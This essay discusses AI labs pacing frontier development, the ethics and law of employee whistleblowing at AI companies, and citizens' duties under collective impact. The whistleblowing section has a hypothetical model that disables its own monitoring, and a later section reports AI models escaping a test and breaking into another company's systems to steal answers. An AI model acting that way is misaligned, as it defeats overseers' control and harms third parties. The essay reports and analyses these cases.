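Few people have more influence over AI than Amodei. When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, the leaders of some of the world's other large AI companies added their support within two days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). On 30 November, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He writes that the company wanted time to align the model better and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

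Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and presumably they will use the better methods when the run begins.

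Amodei also promised a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable. He would like a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran these proposals through the AI Futures Project's model as well. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

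| Measure | What it postpones | By how long | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
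| 60-day wait for every new model | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The waiting period achieves more than the longer training delay because it applies again to each new model, but it doesn't stop work either. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplied 14 days by six generations of models and got 84 days, generously assuming that nothing progresses during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

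These estimates look more precise than they are. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The two sets of figures are roughly consistent, but they come from one model, so they don't confirm each other. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant to test how much depends on how quickly AI gets better at judging which research results will have real value. AI outperforms the top human experts in June 2027 if that improvement is fast, and in February 2029 if it is slow. A 20-month error in the date doesn't mean an equally large error in the effect of a delay, because the dates with and without the delay would both move. It would also be odd if postponing one training run by six weeks set AI back by much more than six weeks. The true figure is probably between two days and six weeks, and closer to the lower end if research did continue at full speed.

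Even a delay of two and a half days could be very valuable. In an earlier example, the risk of extinction was 20%, and a year of safety work removed a tenth of it. At that rate, two and a half days of work would lower the risk by about 0.014 percentage points, saving 1.1 million lives in expectation. About 425,000 people die in that time, and AI might have saved some of them. So on these invented numbers the delay is clearly worthwhile, though it is far shorter than the years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small.

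Moving staff may matter more than the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from pushing the frontier to alignment projects. Two and a half extra days for about 1,100 safety workers add up to seven and a half years of work. A hundred people who stay in alignment for a year do a hundred years of work. Even if they are half as good as experienced safety researchers, that is worth more than six times as much as the extra days. Amodei could arrange this without any rival's agreement.

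Some readers of the announcement suspected it was for show. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished training a batch of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that if the company were using the delay as cover, somebody would blow the whistle. The whistleblower would most likely be an engineer with no say over the training schedule. Such an engineer could make the promise harder to break just by knowing what the computers were doing.

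The six-week delay reflects Amodei's beliefs as well as his power. He could probably have delayed for longer, but he thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes companies can build it safely. One commenter defended him with rough numbers, arguing that if things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic leads and 60% of the time when a rival does, stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic. The argument holds if those numbers are right, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate. If so, the first figure might be barely higher than the second, in which case Anthropic would be speeding up the race for almost no benefit and giving Amodei more influence would make things worse.

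Amodei also has options between a six-week delay and giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier company unilaterally pause its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, isn't sure whether it can be right to build superintelligence because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals, but is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Amodei's most important use of the six weeks would be to persuade governments and other companies to slow down with him.

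## Speaking out, staying and resigning

Outsiders mostly can't check whether an AI company keeps its promises, so they depend on staff to notice and report broken ones. An employee who notices one can complain to a manager, go public, resign or keep quiet.

### What inside knowledge adds

Anyone who can easily warn others of a danger should do so. Inside knowledge strengthens the duty because fewer people can give the warning. If a hundred people see smoke, it hardly matters which of them calls the fire brigade, but a night watchman alone in the building has to call. Staff at an AI company are somewhere in between, since hundreds of them may know that a model failed a safety test, and each may assume that a colleague will speak up.

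Whom insiders should tell depends on what they know. A regulator may need to hear exactly how a model helped a tester design a virus, but publishing the details could help a terrorist. Nobody gets hurt if the public learns that managers overruled the safety team. Insiders also know what their colleagues believe, which outsiders can only guess. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Samuel Marks wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. That would be news to a nurse who had assumed that the people in charge saw nothing to worry about.

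Employees also promise to keep their employer's secrets. That promise can't reasonably cover a threat to people's lives, but it is a good reason to report the threat to the smallest audience that can deal with it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more willing to stay and complain, at least for a while.

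Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. Similarly, suppose only three of the ten researchers on a team would object to releasing an unsafe model. If all three have already resigned over the company's general direction, nobody on the team will object when that model is ready. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

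Hirschman saw that exit is less complete when an organisation affects everyone. A customer who changes to another make of car needn't care how the old make performs, but parents who move their child to a private school still live among people whom the state schools educated. Similarly, a researcher who leaves an AI company stops contributing to the danger, but she would die in the same catastrophe as the colleagues who stayed, so she still has good reason to complain from outside.

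Hirschman also worried about people who stay too long. Officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War mostly kept their jobs, and their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters whose objections they could predict and discount. Such people tell themselves that things would be worse without them. That excuse gets stronger as the organisation gets more dangerous, so someone who relies on it may never find a reason to leave. Hirschman didn't think it was always a bad excuse, since an organisation on the verge of disaster needs sensible people inside it. A safety researcher could guard against staying too long by telling a friend outside the company, in advance, what would make her resign.

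### Two theories of whistleblowing

The philosopher Richard De George developed the standard theory of when an employee should tell outsiders about a danger, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. On his view, going public is permissible if

1. the company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public,
2. the employee has told her immediate superior, and
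3. she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

It becomes a duty if, in addition,

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and
5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that the standard theory doesn't fit real whistleblowers. Many reveal wrongdoing that will injure nobody, and few prevent the harm they reveal. For example, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, testified about the launch after the shuttle had exploded and killed its crew. The theory also demands a great deal from people who may have had no part in the wrong, since whistleblowers often lose their careers.

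Davis based the duty on complicity. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she joined the organisation voluntarily, it is doing serious moral wrong, and her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. She must also be justified in believing that the last two conditions are met. Boisjoly fits this theory because, if he had kept quiet, his work would have helped his employer mislead the investigators.

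The theories can give opposite answers about people who see the same danger. Suppose an AI company finds in a test that its new model disables its own monitoring, and then releases the model with a safety report that omits the test. Clara, who has joined the company after all, ran the test and has the results. Anna helped to train the model and heard about the test at lunch. Both have complained all the way up to the board, without success.

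| | Anna (capabilities) | Clara (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of a serious danger and has tried inside channels | yes | yes |
| Could convince an impartial outsider | no | yes |
| Could probably bring about a change by going public | no | yes |
| **Duty under De George's theory** | no, though she may speak | yes |
| Contributes to the wrong through her work | yes | only if her work helps the release look safe |
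| **Duty under Davis's theory** | yes | only in that case |

Under De George's theory, Clara has the duty to speak out because she can do more good by doing so. Under Davis's, the duty falls on Anna, who helped build the model, and also on Clara if, for example, her name is on the report. In that case, resigning quietly doesn't seem enough for either of them, because the model and the report will remain in use after they leave.

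Neither theory is adequate by itself. More plausibly, complicity and the ability to prevent harm can each create a duty to speak out, and someone with both has a stronger duty. If Clara had no part in the release but could stop it by sending one email to a regulator, she should surely send it, whatever Davis's theory implies. And if Anna knows that she is helping to deceive the public, she can't excuse her silence by saying that nobody would listen.

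Both theories apply better to a hidden test than to the general danger of superintelligence. People who disagree about that danger have mostly read the same arguments, so no secret document would settle the matter. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. De George would probably say that Coxon was free to speak but had no duty to. Davis could say that he had a duty, but only if racing to build superintelligence is seriously wrong. Bostrom's calculations about the lives it might save put that in question.

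### The dispute over candour

Insiders often have an alarming opinion but no document to back it up, so people in AI safety have argued for years about whether they must state that opinion. In a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, Leahy and Gabe criticized people who wanted all progress towards AGI to stop but thought this politically impossible. These people publicly supported something milder, such as companies' promises to add safeguards as their models improved, and kept the stronger wish to themselves. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also think it is self-defeating, because every person who stays silent makes a halt look like a fringe idea, which makes it harder for everybody else to support.

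One commenter replied that people don't normally call silence a lie, and that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most staff at the organisations concerned really believed that progress should stop. If they don't, a rule that everyone must say so casts suspicion on people who honestly disagree. A third defended the suspicion with an example. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as having called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs. Altman talked about jobs, and when another witness complained that he hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world.

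Campaigning for a second-best policy is honest, as the minimum wage example shows. But a senator who asks for someone's worst fear is entitled to hear it, so Altman's answer was at best evasive. Silence can also mislead when an audience would expect a warning. If the pretraining lead says nothing about danger, people may conclude that he hasn't thought about it, but if the head of safety says nothing, they are likely to conclude that things are under control. A safety worker therefore has a stronger duty to volunteer bad news than a capabilities worker who believes the same thing, even though she has done less to cause the danger.

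*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that candour also works better. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly within three years. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and five of them praised it strongly. Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, without being rude or claiming certainty. Someone meets this standard if they say that nobody should be allowed to race, but that they are racing because they expect to do it better than the next company.

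This evidence is weak, as Soares partly admits. Most of the politicians and AI workers he approached declined to comment. A friend who had worked on SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, concluded from its defeat that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded instead that its modest demands had made talk of extinction sound insincere. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025, which somewhat supports the friend's view. Another reader of the essay warned that speakers who treat a disputed belief as obvious make listeners feel stupid and reluctant to voice doubts.

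In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau ask anyone who joins an AI company to make it safer, but would prefer an international ban on AGI, to state that preference publicly. They also ask these employees to press the company to promise not to punish staff for stating it, and to announce it if they can't get that promise. They want the AI safety community to praise those who join and speak out, and to be deeply suspicious of the motives of those who join and don't. They argue that working at the company may corrupt people whether or not they speak out, and that silence helps people who only wanted the job hide their motive.

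A safety researcher at Google DeepMind answered that a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce its author's influence. The researcher said senior managers dislike bad publicity and might come to see the whole safety team as troublemakers, so an internal memo would be better. The researcher also didn't think a ban was feasible, and doubted even 50 people at the companies would call for one. Soares thought 12 respected people at a single company could make it normal to say such things there. He suggested that the researcher mention in passing, in an interview about something else, that it would be better if the world stopped. If the company then withdrew permission to give interviews, he said, the researcher would learn that it was using safety research to improve its image.

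The DeepMind researcher replied that press officers exist to prevent bad headlines, and that their decisions reveal little about whether the company's engineers would adopt a safer technique. That is a fair point about large companies, but it doesn't help the public, who hear only what the press office allows. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Carlsmith avoided some of this by reaching an agreement about his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic.

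Another participant, who had worked at OpenAI, remembered being afraid to speak out even when losing the job would hardly have mattered. They advised looking for things to say that are so reasonable that the company would disgrace itself by firing anyone over them. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic said they would probably quit if many people at rival companies shared their wish for a moratorium, but they didn't believe that many did. The researcher may be right, but nobody can count the people who want a moratorium and don't say so.

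These exchanges support a more modest duty than the one Bagiński and Buteau propose. Insiders should answer honestly when asked about the danger and correct false impressions their own work helps create. Beyond that, they can choose when to speak. Treating silence as guilt would also push people to say more than they believe, so their statements would no longer count as evidence.

### Rotblat, Coxon and Robinson

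The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left. He is often described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The first bomb exploded less than seven months after he left.

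Rotblat stopped contributing, but he left silently, so his departure couldn't influence anyone. Scientists who stayed and spoke out had no more influence. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb, but it never reached him. Rotblat gained influence later, through decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

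Unlike Rotblat, Coxon resigned publicly. He announced it on X on 8 September 2026, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he told Axios that he still had shares in OpenAI.

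Giving up money makes a warning more believable. Suppose a senator thinks a worried researcher is equally likely to be sincere or to be advertising how powerful the product is. If 5% of sincere researchers would resign publicly, but only 0.1% of advertisers would, then a researcher who resigns is 50 times as likely to be sincere as to be advertising, which is a probability of about 98%. Signing a letter takes less sacrifice. If 30% of sincere researchers and 10% of advertisers would sign, a signature raises the senator's confidence only to 75%. These numbers are invented, and they concern only whether the researcher is sincere, since someone who gives up a fortune can still be mistaken.

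Evan Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon without resigning. Hubinger, who had put the risk of extinction above 10%, added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. Their posts showed outsiders that people who still worked at the company agreed with Coxon. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. His title also shows the weakness of speaking out while staying, because someone who says his employer may kill everybody and then goes back to work can sound to people outside the field as if he is making a threat.

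Still, the experience of Hubinger and Marks is evidence against the DeepMind researcher's prediction. People noticed what they wrote, and there is no sign that they lost their jobs over it. But Anthropic had talked openly about extinction for years. Employees who wrote the same posts at a company that hadn't might face worse consequences.

David Robinson's case fits Davis's theory unusually well. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A safety report makes a launch look more responsible, so if the launches were reckless, he had helped to make them acceptable. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the resulting failures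 become more serious as AI becomes more capable, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* shows what a large number of employees could agree to say. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One copy lists 1,171 signatories. The number had reached 1,224 the day after publication, and Nolan put it at more than 1,300 in September.

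thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by company from the day of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

More than nine tenths of the staff hadn't signed, even at Anthropic. But the signatories included an unusual number of senior people, among them Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which made signing safer but also less like a protest, because employees were asking the government to do something their employers wanted too.

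Soares thought the signatories had played down the danger. Their statement began by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future, though this wasn't guaranteed. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the bridge's effect on commuting. thezvi shared some of these complaints but thought, probably rightly, that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The DeepMind researcher had doubted that 50 employees would call for a halt, and the 1,300 signatures don't disprove this, because people can support creating a way to slow or stop AI development without wanting to use it.

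### What followed, and what caused it

| Act | What followed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat leaves, December 1944 | The project continues | |
| Employees sign *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it; both pause some work | AI models had broken out of tests |
| Coxon resigns and Hubinger and Marks agree, September 2026 | Amodei largely agrees; he and other leaders call for a slowdown | the break-outs, the July statement, faster progress |
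| Robinson resigns, October 2026 | OpenAI says it is tightening security | the break-outs, earlier criticism |

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to the concerns that employees had raised in July. The break-outs by the companies' models are a simpler explanation. Days before the employees' statement appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) connects the statement with the alarm this caused. According to MPR News, when the companies announced their break-outs, they said they were pausing some evaluations while they improved their safeguards. The break-outs could easily have prompted both the pauses and many of the signatures. On 28 August, a month after the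 statement, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

The quick reaction makes it easier to believe that Coxon changed something. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the posts in which Jan Leike, a more senior researcher, announced his resignation from OpenAI. It also quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei had signed the July statement before Coxon resigned, so he didn't need Coxon to persuade him that slowing down might be necessary. The resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke and how many people listened.

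More senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) points out, and none of them got this response. Coxon happened to speak after the break-outs had prepared the public to listen. A researcher who is thinking of resigning in protest shouldn't expect 169 million views. Anthropic didn't announce the delay to its next training run until 30 November, and many other things had happened by then.

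In Robinson's case there is hardly any visible effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was already tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. The company had also cancelled the launch of a model that week after the model failed safety tests, but Robinson's essay, which appeared on 3 October, can hardly have been the reason.

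### When employee protest changes a company

Protests at technology companies have sometimes worked. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or lose their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign. The company soon released former employees from these agreements.

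Other protests failed. When Google employees held sit-ins in April 2024 against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Success also may not last. After Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

In the successful cases, employees wanted something specific that the company could do at once, and they could embarrass it or stop it from working. Four cases can't establish a rule, particularly since people remember the famous ones, but they suggest why a protest against the whole AI race would be harder to win. A company can cancel a contract and stay much the same, but one that stopped building frontier models would give up its main business. Employees might do better to demand something smaller, such as publishing every failed safety test.

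Employees also have more power when more of them act together. About 90% of OpenAI's staff backed Altman, while about 4% of the staff at the three companies in the table signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A small group can still be powerful if the company can't replace its members, such as the few people able to run pretraining. That power may not last much longer, because a walkout does less damage to a company whose AI does most of the research. Employees who would be willing to strike over a dangerous model therefore have a reason to organise now.

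### What the law protects

The main American law on the subject is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids the developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts to stop them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

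A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and tell them every month what it is doing about the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

SB 53 has two large gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Clara qualifies, but Anna probably doesn't, even though Davis would say that Anna has the stronger duty to speak. The act also limits protection to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, so neither Coxon's posts nor Robinson's essay would be protected. Coxon's warning might also be too general to describe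 a "specific" danger.

An older California law gives Anna some protection. It covers any employee who tells the government or a superior about something she reasonably believes is illegal. But training a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud, which could help if a company lied to investors about its safety tests. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report dangers from AI whether or not anyone has broken a law.

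European law protects some public disclosures, such as warnings to a newspaper, that SB 53 does not. Since August 2026, the European Union's general protections for whistleblowers have covered breaches of its AI Act. They apply to people who go public if they first reported the breach to the authorities and nothing happened, or if they had good reason to believe that the public was in imminent danger.

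## What ordinary citizens owe

The nurse in the earlier examples could change careers, though no argument so far shows that she must. She could also vote with AI in mind, write to her senator, join a march or cancel her chatbot subscription. She has the same excuse for not doing any of these things, which is that doing them would change nothing. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for decades, mostly using examples about driving cars and eating chicken.

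### A drive on a Sunday afternoon

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday, given such cars' effect on the climate. He considers the moral principles that might forbid it and rejects them all. He argues that the drive harms nobody, because no storm or heatwave would have been milder if he had stayed at home. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood. He accepts that people can share in causing a harm that would have happened without them. If five people are pushing an occupied car off a cliff, and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in still helps to kill the passenger. But the sixth person, unlike the Sunday driver, intends the harm and is doing something unusual. He also argues that an act can be permissible even if it would be disastrous for everyone to do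 it, as with choosing not to have children.

He still thinks governments have a duty to act on climate change and citizens have a duty to make them act. In his view, it would be better to enjoy the drive while campaigning to ban Sunday driving than to stay at home and do nothing else. By the same reasoning, the nurse may keep using her chatbot but has to press for better AI laws.

One letter to a senator seems to affect the law about as little as one drive affects the weather. If so small an effect excuses the drive, it should also excuse not writing the letter. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore needs to explain how a single political act can matter, and the explanation might also imply a duty not to drive.

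### A small chance of a large effect

Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that 24 of every 25 customers then have no effect on how many chickens suffer, while the other one causes the suffering of 25. Customers can't tell which sale will trigger an order, so each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, or an average of one chicken per customer. This average is the same for any crate size, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order and raises the number of chickens by the same factor.

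Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies with the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in his stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. By Kagan's reasoning, buying a T-shirt should lead on average to about one more being printed. That would require each buyer to have a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the sale that takes Richard past 18,000. Anyone who knows his sales figures can see that the chance is practically zero.

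Budolfson thinks real markets often work like this. Some meat goes out of date at every stage between the farm and the shop, and this surplus absorbs one customer's decision before it reaches a farmer. Similarly, if one candidate has a safe lead, the chance of casting the deciding vote is almost zero, however many people vote.

The size of the surplus, and whether it stays constant, is a factual question. A shop that sells fewer chickens year after year will probably keep fewer spare ones. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) gives a more general reply. If the surplus would absorb the effect of everyone likely to change their behaviour, those people are powerless as a group too. Richard would print no more T-shirts even if 1,000 extra customers bought them, so those customers have no more reason to act as a group than as individuals.

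So the nurse should ask how close a decision is. A letter to a senator who has already promised to vote for a bill, like one more T-shirt sale, is unlikely to change the outcome. It has a much better chance if the senator is undecided and the bill is one vote short.

### Helping without making the difference

Kagan's argument needs a trigger, and some cases don't seem to have one. In an example that Julia Nefsky takes from Derek Parfit, ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand people at its edge each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will carry it to the men. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, too little for him to feel. Giving up a single pint seems pointless, but if all ten thousand people do it, they end the men's suffering.

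Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, thinks an act can be useful even if it makes no difference. Many people vote because they believe their vote helps to elect their candidate, though they don't expect it to decide the election, and she thinks they are right. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, explains that on Nefsky's view an act can help to bring about a result if the result might fail to happen partly because too few people acted that way, and might happen partly because enough of them did. Bailing out a sinking ship doesn't help if infallible pumps are about to start anyway. A law on AI could fail for lack of public support or pass because of it, so by this test the nurse's letter can help.

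A citizen doesn't have to write every letter. Nefsky regards the duty as imperfect, Immanuel Kant's term for a duty that leaves some choice about when to act. She agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a single Sunday drive isn't wrong. A person fails in the duty by refraining from such drives too rarely over the years.

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that if pouring in a pint is useless, it is hard to see why it counts as doing one's part. This challenges the seemingly simpler view that everyone should do their part in a joint effort, whether or not it achieves anything. If expressing solidarity is enough, people could keep their water and hold up a supportive banner. Similarly, posting a slogan about AI may show that the nurse cares, but it is a poor substitute for something that might affect a law.

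Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by the standards she sets for rival views. One of these standards is that the reason to act must not be outweighed by a minor inconvenience. This is a real gap, because knowing that a letter can help doesn't tell the nurse whether writing it is worth an evening. To decide that, she needs at least a rough estimate of how much good it might do.

### The value of one vote

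Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would lower the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, the vote saves

1/10,000,000 × 0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 0.82 expected lives

The population figure is reliable. The chance of casting the decisive vote is an estimate that Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin calculated from state polls a week before the 2008 presidential election. They got about 1 in 10 million for voters in a few closely contested states, such as New Mexico and Virginia, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a guess, since nobody knows how much any politician would change the risk.

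The result is proportional to each input. It also depends on the voter's chance of being right, as with the lobbyists' views on AI policy. A voter with a 60% chance of picking the better candidate achieves a fifth as much as one who is certain to pick correctly. The last column of the table assumes that a good charity can save a life for $5,000.

| Assumptions | Expected lives saved | Equivalent donation |
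|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.82 | $4,100 |
| 60% chance of picking the better candidate | 0.16 | $820 |
| 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election | 0.14 | $680 |
| 1 in a billion chance, as in a very safe state | 0.008 | $41 |
| Risk falls by 0.001 points instead of 0.1 | 0.008 | $41 |
| 1 in 60 million chance, 0.01 points, 60% right | 0.003 | $14 |

Even the value in the last row justifies the hour it takes to vote. But the value is zero if the candidates would do the same thing about AI, so the nurse should find out whether they differ before voting on this issue. An hour spent learning that could be worth more than the hour spent voting, particularly if she tells her friends.

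The same method works for a letter, but the inputs are even harder to estimate. A letter has less influence than a vote if an assistant just adds it to a tally, and perhaps more if it is the only letter the office receives on the subject that month.

### Paying for a chatbot

The nurse pays $20 a month for her chatbot, or $240 a year. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. If she subscribes to ChatGPT, her payments make up about one 200-millionth of that revenue.

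Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and that one year's revenue funds the work behind a tenth of that risk. That year's revenue then causes 8.2 million expected deaths, and her share is about 0.04 of a death. That would be a lot of harm in exchange for help drafting letters. But Kagan warns against treating a person's share of a total as the effect of her act. Her $240 has that effect only if the company increases its spending on dangerous research in proportion to its revenue. Some of her money pays for the computers that answer her questions, and a company that plans its training runs in billions of dollars won't change them because of one customer.

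Cancelling might also just make room for someone else. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, gives the example of a country that limits emissions by selling a fixed number of permits. If I buy less of what a polluting firm makes, it needs fewer permits, and another firm buys the spare permits and pollutes instead. Similarly, if an AI company is short of computing power, it can sell another customer the capacity the nurse gives up.

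She may still be complicit. Budolfson doubts that buying a factory-farmed chicken makes anyone complicit, because if one purchase doesn't affect the farm's revenue, it doesn't benefit the farmer. This defence works less well for her, since the company receives her $240 directly. But she deserves hardly any blame on the accounts of complicity that seemed most plausible for employees, because her contribution is tiny and she doesn't share the company's aims.

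In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value if people build it soon, but he wouldn't worry about using it for ordinary tasks. He objects to investing in any AI company that might run short of money. A large customer is closer to an investor than to an ordinary user. A hospital group that signs a contract with OpenAI worth $50 million a year provides a thousandth of the company's revenue, and it can ask for safety test results before it signs.

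If the nurse wants to cancel anyway, how she uses the $240 probably matters more than the cancellation. At $5,000 a life, donating it would save 0.048 of a life, slightly more than her whole share of the harm in the example, but she could also get that $240 by giving up television.

### Singer and Murphy on how much to do

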